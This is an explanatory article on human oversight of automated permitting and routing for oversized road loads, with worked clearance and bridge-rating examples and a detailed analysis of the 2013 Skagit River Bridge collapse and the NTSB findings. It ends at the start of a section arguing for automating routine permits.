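# Human supervision of automated permits and routes for oversized road loads

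## How permits and routes for oversized loads are decided

An oversized load is a vehicle or cargo that exceeds any legal limit on width, height, length or weight. Typical examples are cranes, transformers, turbine parts, excavators and factory-built houses. An oversized load needs a permit to travel on public roads. The permit usually names a route, because roads that are safe for ordinary trucks include overpasses that a tall load would hit and bridges that a heavy one would damage.

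For decades, permit staff planned routes for oversized loads by hand, using paper maps and lists of clearances. Software now does much of this work, and often nobody reviews a routine application before the permit is issued. Staff still review the largest loads, refuse permits, and handle cases the software cannot resolve. People disagree about whether these are the right places for human involvement. Some would give the main responsibility to the carrier, others to an official who examines each case before a permit is issued, and others to the people who write the rules in advance. Some would count a human check only where there is evidence that it works.

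### Who grants the permit

In North America, a vehicle generally needs a permit if it is wider than 8.5 feet or taller than 13.5 to 14 feet, according to *The Benefits of Automated Permitting, Routing, and Bridge Analysis Systems*, a paper from Bentley Systems, which sells permit software. Length limits vary more. The Oregon Department of Transportation's *Over-Dimension Operations* gives typical weight limits of 80,000 lb in total, 20,000 lb on a single axle and 34,000 lb on a tandem (a pair of axles close together).

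The federal government sets some of these limits, but the states issue the permits. GAO (2015), the audit office of Congress, found that each state had developed its own size and weight rules around the federal ones and that permitting practices differed between states. A load that crosses five states therefore needs five permits. Counties and cities may also require their own. Schaefer and Todd (2018), in *Best Practices in Permitting Oversize and Overweight Vehicles*, reviewed nine states for the Federal Highway Administration after an oversized load struck the Skagit River Bridge in Washington State in 2013 and brought down part of it. They found that Nebraska left carriers to contact each local agency, while Maryland's system also issued permits for the city of Baltimore.

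Most of the argument concerns single-trip permits, which cover one journey on one route. Colorado's annual permits instead set fixed maximum dimensions and let holders choose their own roads, with the help of maps and a routing tool that the state provides.

In most of Australia, the National Heavy Vehicle Regulator issues the permit, but it needs the consent of every road manager along the route. A road manager is the body that controls a road. This is a state agency for the main highways and usually a local council for the streets at either end. Each road manager can refuse or attach conditions, and one slow council can delay a trip of a thousand kilometres. Australian authorities have begun to automate some of these consents.

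### From the application to a route

A carrier with an online account enters the start and end of the trip, the width, height and length of the loaded vehicle, the weight on each axle and the distances between axles. Nobody measures the load at this stage, so a carrier who forgets to include an exhaust stack in the height gets a route for a lower load than the one on the trailer.

The design of the application form also matters. Nebraska's system once let carriers describe a load's height as "legal", meaning under 14 feet 6 inches, without giving a number. Nebraska officials told Schaefer and Todd that only four bridges in the state had less clearance than that, but the software did not reliably identify routes that included them. The state now requires carriers to enter a number.

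The software then checks whether the axle weights and gross weight are allowed for the type of permit, and in several states it also looks up the carrier. If the carrier is under a federal out-of-service order, Colorado's system rejects the application, while Kansas sends it to a person.

The route search needs a map that shows each side of a divided highway as a separate one-way segment, along with every ramp, flyover and turnaround. Staff attach restrictions to the segments: vertical clearances, construction zones, forbidden turns, posted weight limits on bridges, and roads closed to all permit loads. AASHTOWare's *Using BrR with an Automated OS/OW Permitting & Routing System* (2022), a presentation on software from the association of state highway officials, describes this design, which is the usual one.

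Excluding a segment is then simple arithmetic. Take a load of height *h*, a safety buffer *b* and a segment whose lowest clearance is *c*. The segment stays in the search only if

*h* + *b* ≤ *c*.

The software makes similar comparisons for width, length and posted weight, and excludes a segment if the load fails any of them. The exclusions apply only to that load. An 18-foot clearance does not restrict a 17-foot load, to use AASHTOWare's example, but it would stop one of 18 feet 6 inches. From the remaining segments, the software picks the path with the lowest total distance, time or other measure chosen by the authority. If every path contains an excluded segment, there is no route to issue. According to AASHTOWare, the comparisons take under a second for a whole state, and the search takes under a second more.

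The clearance buffer allows for measurement errors, bouncing trailers and similar problems. When Schaefer and Todd reviewed state buffers, Iowa used at most 2 inches, Nebraska 3 and North Dakota 4. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Section 734-082-0025* sets a buffer of 4 inches but lets a senior official approve a smaller one for a single movement after reviewing the clearance measurements.

### Overpasses with more than one height

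The clearance under many overpasses varies by lane because the road slopes or the structure arches. Kansas, Nebraska and Iowa all used the lowest clearance over any lane, which the trade calls the "minimum of the maximum". Texas did the same in its automated search, so only an official could approve a load for the higher lane.

The lowest figure is the cautious choice for the overpass, but it pushes loads that would have fitted off the freeway and onto smaller roads, which have hazards of their own. Oregon, whose system opened to all carriers in May 2025, now routes by individual lane on Interstate highways, where it holds a clearance for each lane. Oregon Department of Transportation's *Transforming Permitting Through Automation* (2026) presents this as a way to keep big loads on the freeways without reducing safety. That may be right, but the document is an entry for an award and gives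 no figures on bridge strikes. Lane-level routing does change the driver's role, because the permit protects the bridge only if the truck is in the correct lane when it gets there, whereas any lane will do under the older method.

### Whether the bridges can carry the load

A clearance is a number in a table, but a bridge's capacity for a particular truck takes engineering analysis. A load rating compares the effect of the vehicle with the strength that the bridge has to spare. Leaving out the safety factors that engineers add, the calculation is

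rating = (capacity − effect of the bridge's own weight) ÷ effect of the vehicle,

and a result below 1 means that the vehicle should not cross. Gross weight alone is not enough for this. Put 60,000 lb on a single point in the middle of a simple 40-foot span and the bending moment there is 600,000 foot-pounds. Spread the same weight over three equal axles ten feet apart, with the middle one at midspan, and it falls to 400,000. That is why the form asks for every axle and every gap.

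Rating every bridge in a state would take too long, because the carrier is waiting at a screen and should get an answer within about a minute. By AASHTOWare's figures, a server can rate 40 to 50 simple bridges a second but only 4 or 5 complex ones, and a state has thousands of bridges. The software therefore finds a route based on dimensions alone, then rates only the bridges on that route. There are a few hundred at most, and rating them takes up to about 15 seconds. If one fails, the software adds the road over it to the restrictions and searches again. It stops when every bridge it can rate on the route passes, or when no route is left.

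The program checks only the bridges it can rate, which AASHTOWare estimates at 90 percent or more of a typical state's bridges. For the rest, it lists several quick substitutes, such as axle-weight limits or a simple comparison of bending moments. Another option is to model the bridges with known low capacity first and assume that any bridge without a model can carry all but the heaviest loads. That could be reasonable if engineers have found the weak bridges. But someone makes this assumption before any application arrives, and the method does not require it to be disclosed on the permit.

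### Conditions, issue and referral

The software usually adds conditions to the route, most often on travel hours and escort vehicles (also called pilot cars in America), which travel with an oversized load to warn of hazards. State highway officials have agreed on voluntary model rules, which SC&RA (2025), the trade association of specialised hauliers, set out at a meeting in Montréal. Under these rules, a load between 12 and 14 feet wide needs one escort in front, and a wider load needs one at each end. Thirty states had adopted this width rule at the time. If the load is taller than 14 feet 6 inches, the front escort carries a pole that touches a low structure before the load does. Travel is allowed in daylight from Monday to Saturday, and each state decides whether to allow it on Sundays.

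The software then either approves the permit without a person examining the application, which is called auto-issue, or refers the application to a person. The auto-issue limit is the size or weight above which an application is referred. Other factors can also trigger a referral, such as a route through a road authority that wants to see each case. Referred applications are called exceptions, meaning cases that the automated process cannot or should not settle alone. A closed road or a missing clearance can cause an exception. Every superload is also an exception, because a superload is a load so large or heavy that the authority requires individual review, often with an engineering check of bridges.

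Roads can change after a permit is issued. Most of the states that Schaefer and Todd reviewed checked new restrictions against active permits and emailed the affected carriers. Colorado's email told carriers to call the permit office for guidance between 7:30 a.m. and 4:30 p.m. Carriers who needed to speak to someone outside those hours had to wait for the office to open, even though the software could issue permits at midnight.

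### Two loads, worked through

Suppose a state uses the federal reviewers' benchmark as its limits: 14 feet wide, 14 feet 6 inches high, 110 feet long and 150,000 lb. It uses the lowest clearance at each overpass and applies a 4-inch buffer. The loads, roads and bridges in this example are invented.

The first load is a piece of mining equipment that, on its trailer, is 13 feet wide, 13 feet 10 inches high, 88 feet long and 140,000 lb. The direct route is 60 miles of Interstate, with one overpass that has a clearance of 14 feet 0 inches over the right lane and 15 feet 0 inches over the left. The load's height plus buffer is 14 feet 2 inches, so the software rejects that segment, although the load would physically clear even the right lane by 2 inches. The software next finds a 71-mile route by state highway, but rejects it because a river bridge rates at 0.93. On the third route, which is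 78 miles, all the bridges pass, and the permit is issued without anyone having seen it, on condition that the load has a front escort and travels in daylight. If the state had routed by lane, the load could have taken the 60-mile route on condition that it kept left at the overpass, provided that the Interstate bridges also passed.

The second load is the same except that it is 15 feet 2 inches high. This is above the limit, so the application goes to a person regardless of the search result. With the buffer, the load needs 15 feet 6 inches of clearance, which rules out both lanes at the Interstate overpass. The permit officer may accept a longer route that the software proposes, ask the carrier for a route survey (a check of the actual road for clearances and obstacles before the load moves), require an escort with a height pole, or refuse the permit.

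### How far auto-issue has spread

In 2017, Schaefer and Todd found that 30 states had systems that issued single-trip permits around the clock without human involvement, and that 20 of these met the benchmark. In *Baseline Assessment of Automated Permit Systems*, O'Rourke and Purdy (2024) counted 40 such states as of December 2021, at least 22 of which met the benchmark. They give the benchmark as 14 feet high and 14 feet 6 inches wide, which reverses the 2017 height and width. This looks like a slip, because the limits in their table put between 20 and 23 states at the 2017 benchmark, depending on how one reads a few gaps, but no more than 19 at the reversed one, fewer than the 22 they report.

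The bare count of states hides a very wide spread in what they let through. These are some of the 2021 limits that O'Rourke and Purdy list:

| State | Width | Height | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 8 ft 6 in | 13 ft 6 in | legal length | 120,000 lb |
| Massachusetts | 12 ft | 13 ft 6 in | 80 ft | 130,000 lb |
| Virginia | 14 ft | 14 ft | 100 ft | 115,000 lb |
| Colorado | 14 ft | 15 ft 3 in | 110 ft | 150,000 lb |
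| Illinois | 16 ft | 17 ft | 200 ft | 299,000 lb |
| Texas | 20 ft | 18 ft 11 in | 125 ft | 254,300 lb |

Some states, they add, set their limits so low that the system makes little difference, and others own one and leave auto-issue switched off.

Newer counts come from less neutral sources. Around the start of 2024, an SC&RA official wrote in the trade magazine Crane Hot Line that nine states still required human review for many single-trip permits. SC&RA's December 2025 slides list "6 remaining states" under that year's agenda. Oregon Department of Transportation's *Oregon OD Permit Replacement Project* describes the state as joining 44 others with similar systems. The last two figures agree if SC&RA's six still included Oregon, which would leave about five states. California is one of them, and its highway patrol has applied for a federal grant to pay for a system, according to Crane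 Hot Line's *California Advances Plan for 24/7 Auto-Issue OS/OW Permits*. None of these newer counts includes a list of limits, so they cannot show whether the typical limit has risen since 2021.

Among states with automated systems, the share of permits issued automatically varies and is not always a majority. Maryland and Kansas each told Schaefer and Todd that about 70 percent of permits were auto-issued. Iowa State University's *Iowa Automated Permitting System Report to Legislature* puts Iowa's share at about half of some 100,000 permits a year as of 2017. Oregon Department of Transportation's *ODOT's online permit service for motor carriers is saving taxpayers* (2026) gives a figure of 45 percent of single-trip permits after a year. The states count different kinds of permit, so these percentages are a poor basis for ranking them.

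These systems are conventional automation. They rely largely on fixed rules, tables of restrictions and route search, so the same application gets the same result until somebody changes a rule or a record. So far, there is little evidence of machine learning or language models in public accounts of permit decisions. Oregon's account of its new system describes programmed logic for escorts and permit types and a rebuilt road map, and mentions neither technique. AASHTO Journal similarly describes the commercial package behind it as analyzing restrictions, load attributes and each authority's preferences. Claims for more advanced methods come from vendors. *AI and LLMs in Freight Permit*, a post by the software vendor NextBillion.ai, recommends models that estimate the probability of approval and language models for edge cases, but the post is marketing and does not document a road authority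 using them.

### Where a person can act

People set the weight limits for automatic permits before any application arrives. The Illinois permit office first issued permits automatically for loads up to 120,000 lb, then raised the limit to 150,000 lb, which covered around 90 percent of permitted loads. The state's bridge engineer later allowed 299,999 lb, according to an Illinois official in Overdrive's *Oversize/overweight permitting and 'harmonization'*, and that decision governs more loads than a permit clerk could examine in years.

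Other people maintain the clearance and restriction data. Iowa measured its clearances with laser scanning, and Texas staff verified each new restriction and posted most within 30 minutes. How far to trust the result is less settled than the software suggests. An Oregon permit analyst, quoted in the state's award entry, is glad that with the new clearance data "the chance of human error is nearly zero". WSDOT's *Bridge Vertical Clearance Trip Planner*, the public clearance tool of Washington State's transport department, warns that its figures "cannot be guaranteed", since new pavement, construction and changed lanes all alter the gap. The warning is more reliable than the analyst's claim, because people still measure the clearances and report new asphalt, and a single wrong entry in the database affects every load that the software sends that way.

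A reviewer examines a single application or route before it is approved, checking whether the load fits the road. A supervisor is answerable for how an automated permit or routing system performs, including how often it gets this wrong, whether or not they see each case. One employee can do both jobs. An override is a decision by either of them to change, refuse or stop what the system has recommended or approved. Permit offices also penalize carriers. In a panel discussion covered by Dills's trade-press report *Overdimensional permitting*, state officials named the loss of auto-issue access as a common first penalty after a bridge strike or similar offence.

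The driver and escort crew have the last chance to catch a mistake, but they can also make a good permit useless. Officials in Kansas and Iowa told Schaefer and Todd that bridge strikes had not fallen much since automation. They attributed most of the strikes to operator error, carriers without permits, or carriers who had left the approved route.

Anyone who works with such a system is prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it, which leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission means following an automated recommendation that is wrong. For example, the software marks a route as clear for the 15-foot-2-inch load, and the reviewer approves it despite an email in the same file from a maintenance crew about three inches of fresh asphalt under one of the overpasses. An error of omission means missing a problem because the system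 did not flag it. For example, a contractor has narrowed a bridge with concrete barriers, but nobody has entered the change. No warning appears, the reviewer does not check the construction schedule, and the load arrives at a gap too small for it.

With auto-issue, there is no reviewer to make either mistake, and a bad permit comes from a bad record or a bad rule. The bias can still affect drivers and supervisors. A driver may trust the permit over the clearance sign on the bridge ahead. A supervisor may take a month without alerts as proof that the month's permits were sound, even though the software can raise alerts only about restrictions that somebody has entered.

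## Carrier responsibility or state review: the Skagit River Bridge collapse

When no employee examines a permit application, someone or something else has to check that the load fits under the bridges on its route. Some states have their software compare the load with every clearance before it issues a permit, but Washington State left that comparison to the carrier. On 23 May 2013, a truck with a valid permit struck the Interstate 5 bridge over the Skagit River, and a span fell into the water. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal transport accident agency, investigated the collapse for almost fourteen months. Its report, *Collapse of the Interstate 5 Skagit River Bridge* (2014), covers the carrier, the drivers and the state in enough detail to test both policies.

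### The case for leaving the check to the carrier

The carrier can measure the load, while the state has only the dimensions entered on a form. Mullen Trucking, the Alberta haulier in the Skagit case, did not know the exact dimensions until its driver had loaded the trailer and measured it. The carrier also has people on the road on the day of the trip. An escort driver can see new asphalt under an overpass, or a lane that a contractor has moved, before anyone has corrected the state's records. WSDOT, the state's transport department, declines to guarantee its public bridge list because road conditions can change before the list is corrected.

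The other argument is that liability gives carriers an incentive to check their routes, because Washington's permits make the operator liable for any damage. If the state certified every route, a carrier could rely on the certificate and save the cost of sending someone to inspect the route. If its load then hit a bridge, the carrier would also have a good argument that the state had told it to go that way.

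In Transport Topics' *Oversize-Load Permit for I-5 Bridge Didn't Guarantee Height Clearances*, a WSDOT spokesman said that carriers in Washington were always responsible for confirming clearances. Many in the industry accepted this. Michael Card, the president of an Oregon trucking company, told the same publication that "all states hold the carrier responsible for any striking of overhead objects". Card's own company would have to pay under that rule, so the view did not come only from officials with departments to protect.

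Another of WSDOT's reasons was that routes and loads vary too much for the state to assess them all. This is much less convincing now that routing software can compare loads with routes across a whole state almost instantly.

### The case for a state check

The state owns the bridges, keeps the clearance records, and has the damage reports from every carrier's accidents, whereas a carrier knows mainly about its own. When an application arrives, the state has the heights of the load and the bridge in separate files and can compare them with little effort. If it doesn't, each carrier has to look up the same bridges in a list that someone else compiled.

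Liability is also a poor safeguard for a bridge like the one at Skagit, because payment after a collapse does not protect the people on the bridge. The bridge dated from 1955 and was "fracture-critical", meaning the failure of one key member could bring down a span because nothing else could take over the load. Some 67,000 vehicles a day had been using it, and replacing the span cost about $8.5 million. A carrier can cover that expense if it has enough insurance. *I-5 Skagit River Bridge Collapse Review*, a peer-reviewed article, includes insurance coverage among the issues that the accident raised.

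The NTSB concluded that protecting bridges was "too vital a state concern" to leave entirely to the carrier. It did not propose to relieve carriers of their responsibility, and it criticised Mullen's planning at length.

It also reversed the incentive argument, arguing that a carrier that can issue itself a permit online, without technical review by the state, has no particular motive to survey the route first. That is a reasonable reading of how Mullen behaved, but it rests on one carrier. The investigators did not compare carriers in states with and without review, so nobody can tell from this case whether a state check makes carriers more or less careful.

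### The permit and the crash

The load was a section of a steel shed for oil-field work, the first of four that Mullen was to haul from Alberta to Vancouver, Washington, for shipment to Alaska. The driver measured the load at 15 feet 9 inches high and 11 feet 6 inches wide, using a telescoping pole and a tape whose numbers had partly worn away. Investigators later measured 15 feet 11 inches at the tallest corner, although by then the crash had bent the load. The whole vehicle weighed 88,700 lb, which was within the legal limit for its axles, so the strength of the bridges was not a factor in the decision.

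Mullen's permit coordinator chose a route and entered it on WSDOT's website with the load's dimensions. The site issued the permit automatically, and no WSDOT employee saw the request. For the 72 miles of Interstate 5 that included the bridge, the permit read "Route OK", followed by a disclaimer that WSDOT did not guarantee height clearances. The disclaimer appeared in three places. The permit also required an escort vehicle with a height pole in front of the load on the Interstate, but none behind. It listed no bridge clearances and gave no lane instructions.

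At about 7:05 on a clear evening, the truck approached the bridge in the right lane at about 60 mph, with the escort vehicle roughly 400 feet ahead. Another truck was overtaking on the left at about 64 mph. Mullen's driver felt "squeezed" and moved to the right. The top right corner of the load hit the frame at the entrance and then hit the curved steel braces above the road one after another. One of these blows pulled down a main member at the top of the bridge. The member buckled, and the 160-foot span collapsed.

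Two vehicles fell when the bridge collapsed, and three people suffered minor injuries. Bridge Design & Engineering reports that a state trooper, Sean O'Connell, was later killed while managing the detour traffic.

### What a comparison would have found

WSDOT's bridge list gave two clearances for the southbound side of the bridge, a minimum of 14 feet 5 inches and a maximum of 17 feet 3 inches. The permitted height was 15 feet 9 inches, 16 inches above the minimum and 18 inches below the maximum. Any program or clerk comparing it with the minimum would have flagged the bridge. The driver's two-inch measuring error did not affect this, because the load's actual height of 15 feet 11 inches was also between the two clearances.

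According to the list's instructions, a load taller than the minimum clearance but shorter than the maximum should clear the bridge, but the operator had to work out the proper lane. The list did not give clearances by lane, so a reviewer who relied on it could not have written "use the left lane" on the permit unless they happened to know the bridge. They could still have refused the permit, asked for a route survey, or telephoned the bridge office.

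After the collapse, investigators took 280 measurements of the southbound clearance on the three similar spans that were still standing. These are the lowest readings at each position, and the gap that each would have left above the load:

| Position across the road | Lowest clearance | Gap for a 15 ft 9 in load | Gap for a 15 ft 11 in load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot of the right-hand barrier | 14 ft 9 in | −12 in | −14 in |
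| Right edge line | 15 ft 8 in | −1 in | −3 in |
| Middle of the right lane | 16 ft 11½ in | 14½ in | 12½ in |
| Line between the lanes | 17 ft 8 in | 23 in | 21 in |
| Middle of the left lane | 17 ft 11 in | 26 in | 24 in |

The state's minimum clearance matches the clearance at the barrier, after allowing for the roughly three inches that WSDOT subtracted from its measurements for safety. The figure therefore applied to the edge of the shoulder, where no truck was supposed to drive, but the list did not include that detail. Blocking permits based on this figure would have stopped nearly every overheight load on this stretch of the Interstate, including loads that could have used the left lane with more than a foot to spare.

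On the bridge, the right lane narrowed from 12 feet to 11 feet 4 inches, 2 inches less than the width of the load. The painted lines added a little width, and the NTSB put the driver's total margin at 2 inches. However well he steered within the lane, the load's top right corner would have been close to the edge line, where the clearance was between 15 feet 8 inches and 15 feet 11 inches. At the moment of impact, the corner was 2 inches beyond the line. To get through, the load had to take up at least 21 inches of the left lane, or nearly 4 feet to have 6 inches of room overhead.

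Clearances by lane would have helped only if WSDOT had measured the lowest point over each lane. The middle of the right lane had 17 feet of clearance, and a reviewer or a program with that number would have approved the lane. But a load as wide as the lane has to clear the lowest point, which was 15 feet 8 inches over the right lane. With that number, the software would have rejected the right lane and found the left one without any human judgement about the individual trip, though somebody would have had to decide years earlier to measure clearance at the edges.

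### The people on the carrier's side

Mullen had a better safety record than similar carriers. Canadian auditors had rated it "Satisfactory" two months before the crash, and in the previous two years American roadside inspectors had not ordered any of its drivers out of service. If carrier responsibility works anywhere, it should work with a company like this, yet Mullen's checks failed.

The first was the permit coordinator, whose full-time job was to obtain permits for oversized loads. The NTSB could not establish whether the coordinator misread the entry for the bridge or never looked it up. Either way, the driver did not get the warning contained in the list's two figures. Mullen could also have hired a second escort vehicle to control the traffic behind the load, but the permit did not require one and Mullen did not provide it.

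Mullen also did not survey the route. Washington advised carriers to do so but did not require it, and a survey would have delayed the trip. The NTSB explains the omission by the carrier's experience rather than by automation bias, which here would mean trusting "Route OK" too much. In the roughly six months before the collapse, Mullen had taken 53 oversized loads across the same bridge. All of them got through, including the tallest, which at 16 feet 4 inches was 7 inches higher than the permitted height of the load that hit the bridge.

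This is weak evidence because it can't rule out even an appalling strike rate. If each crossing had a 5 percent chance of a strike, a run of 53 crossings without one would still happen about once in fifteen tries (0.95⁵³ ≈ 0.07). The loads also varied in width from 9 to 15 feet, and the NTSB does not know which lanes they used. Some of the tall ones may have been in the left lane, in which case they showed nothing about the right lane. Mullen seems not to have known why its loads had passed.

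A survey might not have prevented the collision either. Surveyors usually drive the route with a height pole on an escort vehicle. A pole tests one point across the lane, and the handbook for Washington's escort drivers recommended measuring bridge lanes at their midpoint. At the midpoint of this lane, a pole set to 16 feet 2 inches would have passed with more than 9 inches to spare, so a surveyor who followed the handbook could have reported that the lane was clear. Skipping the survey was still a mistake, because it was the carrier's best opportunity to study the bridge before the trip.

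The same problem affected the escort driver on the day of the collapse. She had worked as an escort driver since 1982 and had a current state certificate. She set her pole 5 inches above the height on the permit, as her training recommended. The pole stood near the right end of her front bumper but leaned inward, so its tip was about 25 inches inside the right side of the vehicle. The NTSB calculated that it would have touched the bridge only if her right tyre had been on the edge line. She told investigators she thought she had been in the centre of the lane, although a police officer had noted that she was "trying to hug the fog line" (the edge line). She said the pole had not touched anything, but another motorist said he had watched it hit four or five parts of the bridge. The investigators could not determine whether it had hit the bridge.

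She was also on the phone. She had made or taken five calls in the last half hour, which took up about half of her driving time, and the last one continued onto the bridge, where she was supposed to be checking the clearance. She was using a hands-free set, which was legal, to discuss the next day's route with her husband, who was also her business partner. She was worried about whether the load would clear a pedestrian bridge.

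Even an attentive escort driver would have been too close to the truck to warn its driver in time. At 60 mph, the 400 feet between the vehicles gave him about four and a half seconds to react. Washington's training handbook called for a gap of about 10 seconds and 865 feet, and Mullen's own manual for at least 1,000 feet. The truck driver was partly responsible for the short gap, since he could have dropped back. The escort driver would have needed to warn him before the bridge, at the border post where they met and agreed on a radio channel. State rules required them to discuss the route, but she did not mention the narrow lanes or the low edge. A passenger from another car told police that, after the crash, the escort driver said she should have had the truck driver move to the middle of the road.

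The truck driver had held a commercial licence for 22 years and had taken oversized loads over the bridge four or five times. He did not know the clearances on his route, and the NTSB thought that a careful driver would have checked them himself. When the other truck came alongside, he had few choices. In his flat mirrors, the load hid any traffic 200 feet back across a strip more than 23 feet wide. He had no rear escort, so changing lanes would have been dangerous. He moved away from the other truck, towards a brace he did not know about.

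Of the 18 signs in the last mile before the bridge, two warned of reduced width and none warned of low clearance. Washington put up low-clearance signs only where the clearance over a travel lane was below 15 feet 3 inches, and this bridge's clearance was higher. Eighteen other states would have required a sign at this bridge.

On paper, the system had several layers. If four people each miss one bad route in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad route in ten thousand gets past all of them. The Daily Herald's *NTSB says systemic errors led to I-5 bridge collapse* quotes board member Mark Rosekind as saying "there were holes in every one of these slices of cheese". The holes were in the same place, which matters more than their number. WSDOT relied on the carrier to find the lane. Any gap in the coordinator's knowledge passed to the truck driver. The escort driver took the height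 from the permit and the method from a handbook that had her test the middle. The carrier's great advantage is supposed to be its people on the road, but as far as the report shows, no one on the trip knew the clearance at the edge of the right lane.

### The strike records

The state had another reason to worry about this bridge, because nine of the bridge's ten inspection reports over the previous decade recorded damage from high loads. The routine inspection of August 2012 listed dents or nicks in eight places. In November of that year, six months before the collapse, an inspector found that a northbound load had torn steel at one entrance and bent the braces behind it. The damage needed a repair of the highest routine priority. The record of Mullen's 53 trips starts four days after that November inspection.

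WSDOT's bridge office did not report strikes to the office that handled commercial vehicles, so none of this information reached the people who issued permits. The NTSB found the same problem in other states. The bridge staff treated each strike as a repair job. They recorded 92 high-load strikes across all of Washington's bridges between January 2008 and May 2013, ten of which caused critical damage. The NTSB thought these records omitted some strikes.

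With the information, the permit office could have required individual review for tall loads on bridges with a history of strikes, as the NTSB suggests among other measures. In an automated system, this takes a single entry in the restriction table. Matching strikes to permits would also show whether the trucks that hit bridges had permits and were on their approved routes, which neither office could determine alone. WSDOT had a decade of dents but no systematic way to find this out. If most of the trucks had no permit or had left their approved route, as officials in Kansas and Iowa believe happens in their states, better permit checks will not do much. If the trucks were on the approved route, the fault is in the data or the rules.

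To deal with this, the NTSB asked the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) to write a guide for states on how to collect strike data, pass it from bridge inspectors to permit offices, and test whether a countermeasure works. FHWA states that it addressed the board's key recommendations through a project on training materials and state certification for escort drivers. That project helps with a different failure in the same accident but does not give permit offices any strike data.

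### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made four recommendations to WSDOT:

- Revise the bridge list to give clearances by lane for all structures.
- Revise the permit process to include "a state evaluation of the route's overhead clearances and lane widths", set against the dimensions that the carrier submits.
- Require an escort vehicle both in front and behind on any segment where the load is as wide as the lane or wider.
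- Provide a map-based tool for looking up the bridge clearances on a particular route.

The NTSB objected that Washington's permit process involved no technical review, and it recommended a state evaluation. It did not require a person to carry out that evaluation, although people sometimes cite the accident as proof that an official should look at every permit. Every check the NTSB listed is a comparison of numbers, which software can do more reliably than a clerk with a printed list.

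Under the recommendations, the height comparison would have flagged the bridge for the Skagit load. The lane figures, if they included the edges, would have ruled out the right lane but not the left. The width comparison (11 feet 6 inches against 11 feet 4 inches) would have added a rear escort, who could hold back traffic while the truck changed lanes. The permit would then have specified the lane and the milepost. The state would have assessed the route without an official examining the application.

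A human reviewer would have been useful where the numbers were missing or doubtful. A reviewer who saw a minimum and a maximum nearly three feet apart, with no indication of which lane each applied to, should have stopped to ask. But a reviewer who only repeated the comparison in the list's instructions would have learned no more than Mullen's coordinator did, and the carrier might then have believed that someone had checked.

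The board also asked states to ban escort drivers from using telephones except in emergencies or to report hazards. It asked the association of state highway officials for a way to reproduce all the dimensions of a load on an escort vehicle, because a single pole cannot do this. It asked for a special licence endorsement for drivers of oversized loads, since anyone with a commercial licence could haul one.

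### The argument over blame

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB put the carrier's route planning first, the escort driver second and the state third. A column in the trade publication Truckinginfo argued that this order was backwards and that the state was "about 80% responsible". The columnist argued that a trucker could not be expected to plan a route with insufficient data on the bridges. The state had approved the route, and the load complied with its permit. In the columnist's view, the only remedies that would have prevented the accident were better clearance data, better access to it for carriers, and warning signs before the bridge.

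The state's records listed the bridge's minimum clearance as well as the clearance at its tallest part, and included instructions for loads whose height fell between the two. The column is partly based on the mistaken belief that the records gave only the higher figure, so anyone who checked them would have seen plenty of room. Mullen had a warning available and did not act on it. The load was also about two inches taller than the permit allowed, although this did not affect the outcome.

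The rest of the objection is stronger. WSDOT controlled all three of those remedies, and a sign would have reached both drivers even after everyone else had failed. The state also chose to print "Route OK" for a route that it had not compared with its own clearances. A disclaimer settles who pays without showing a driver which lane to use. The evidence does not support the 80 percent figure or any other, and the NTSB does not divide blame into shares. It described the cause as deficiencies in an "interdependent system of safeguards".

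Shorter accounts of the collapse can omit the state's role. An NTSB safety alert gives the probable cause as poor route planning by the carrier and driver and the escort driver's failure to communicate. It leaves out the state's failure to evaluate the permit, which the full NTSB report includes in the probable cause.

### What Washington changed

WSDOT first replaced the bridge's curved braces with straight ones, which gave a clearance of 18 feet across the whole width, according to TSP2's *NTSB Issues Final Report on Washington State Bridge Collapse*. This is the most dependable of the state's remedies because it works even if the carrier and the escort driver both repeat their mistakes, but it fixes only one bridge.

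For the rest of the network, WSDOT launched an online trip planner in January 2015. A driver enters the load's height and a route number and gets a map with coloured dots. According to WSDOT's *Bridge Vertical Clearance Trip Planner Help* (2021), a red dot marks a structure that the load will not pass under, and a yellow dot marks one that it could pass under in the correct lane. With the clearance figures for the old Skagit bridge, the 2013 load would have produced a yellow dot. That is much harder to overlook than a row of four-digit numbers on page 100 of a list, but the driver would still have had to work out which lane to take.

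In FHWA's *Webinar 34*, WSDOT staff explained that the version then in use gave only the minimum and maximum clearance for each overpass, without the lane each came from, and they demonstrated an upgrade that would add the lane. For ramps at the Columbia River interchange, WSDOT's printed *Bridge List* (2024) still gives two clearance figures for each structure, not one for each lane.

The permit process took longer to update. Early in 2014, WSDOT told the NTSB that it was working to add clearance information to its online permit process. The software dated from 1999. Carriers had to type in highways and mileposts by hand, and the software could not check whether the roads connected. WSDOT's *Commercial Vehicle Services* describes the replacement, which private permit agents began using in December 2023 and carriers in February 2024. The new system works out a connected route with turn-by-turn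 directions, blocks carriers that are under an out-of-service order, and connects to tools like the trip planner.

It is unclear whether the permit system checks clearances. WSDOT's description does not mention the system refusing a permit or changing a route because a load is too tall for a bridge. The system may do some of this, since it does handle road restrictions, but the rules for carriers assume that it does not. WSDOT's *Self-issue a permit* states that restrictions appear on the permit and that overheight clearances are "the responsibility of the carrier, not WSDOT". WSDOT's *Commercial vehicle permits* makes applicants responsible for providing their route and verifying its clearances. In the training slides of WSDOT's *Self-Issuer Self Study*, the instructions for the trip planner come after those for paying for and printing the permit.

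On this evidence, Washington has made the carrier's check much easier but has not clearly taken it over, which falls short of what the NTSB asked for in 2014. WSDOT lets carriers issue their own permits for loads up to 16 feet high, 3 inches above the height on the Skagit permit. Carriers issued about 85 percent of the state's permits this way in 2023. Oregon Department of Transportation's *Self-Issue Permits Program* set a maximum height of 15 feet and required a check of the height data before a carrier issued any single-trip permit. Under those rules, the Skagit load would have gone to an official.

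In Washington, a load 15 feet 9 inches high and 11 feet 6 inches wide still qualifies for a permit that no employee reviews. That load would now clear the Skagit River Bridge in either lane. In 2014, however, the NTSB counted eight other truss bridges on the state's Interstates with 15 feet 11 inches or less of clearance over some part of a travel lane. Unless WSDOT has raised them since, a carrier with that load needs to open the planner, notice the yellow dots and find out which lane to use.

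## The case for automating routine permits

Washington lets carriers issue most permits for themselves and leaves them to check the bridges. Many permit agencies and hauliers instead want the authority's own software to compare each load with each road and bridge, decide the routine cases, and send staff only the loads it cannot approve. They argue that routine cases repeat. A trailer with a given weight on each axle strains a given bridge by the same amount whoever owns it, so once an engineer has worked out whether it can cross, there is little to gain from paying someone to work it out again for the next applicant.

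Australia is building a national system on this principle.

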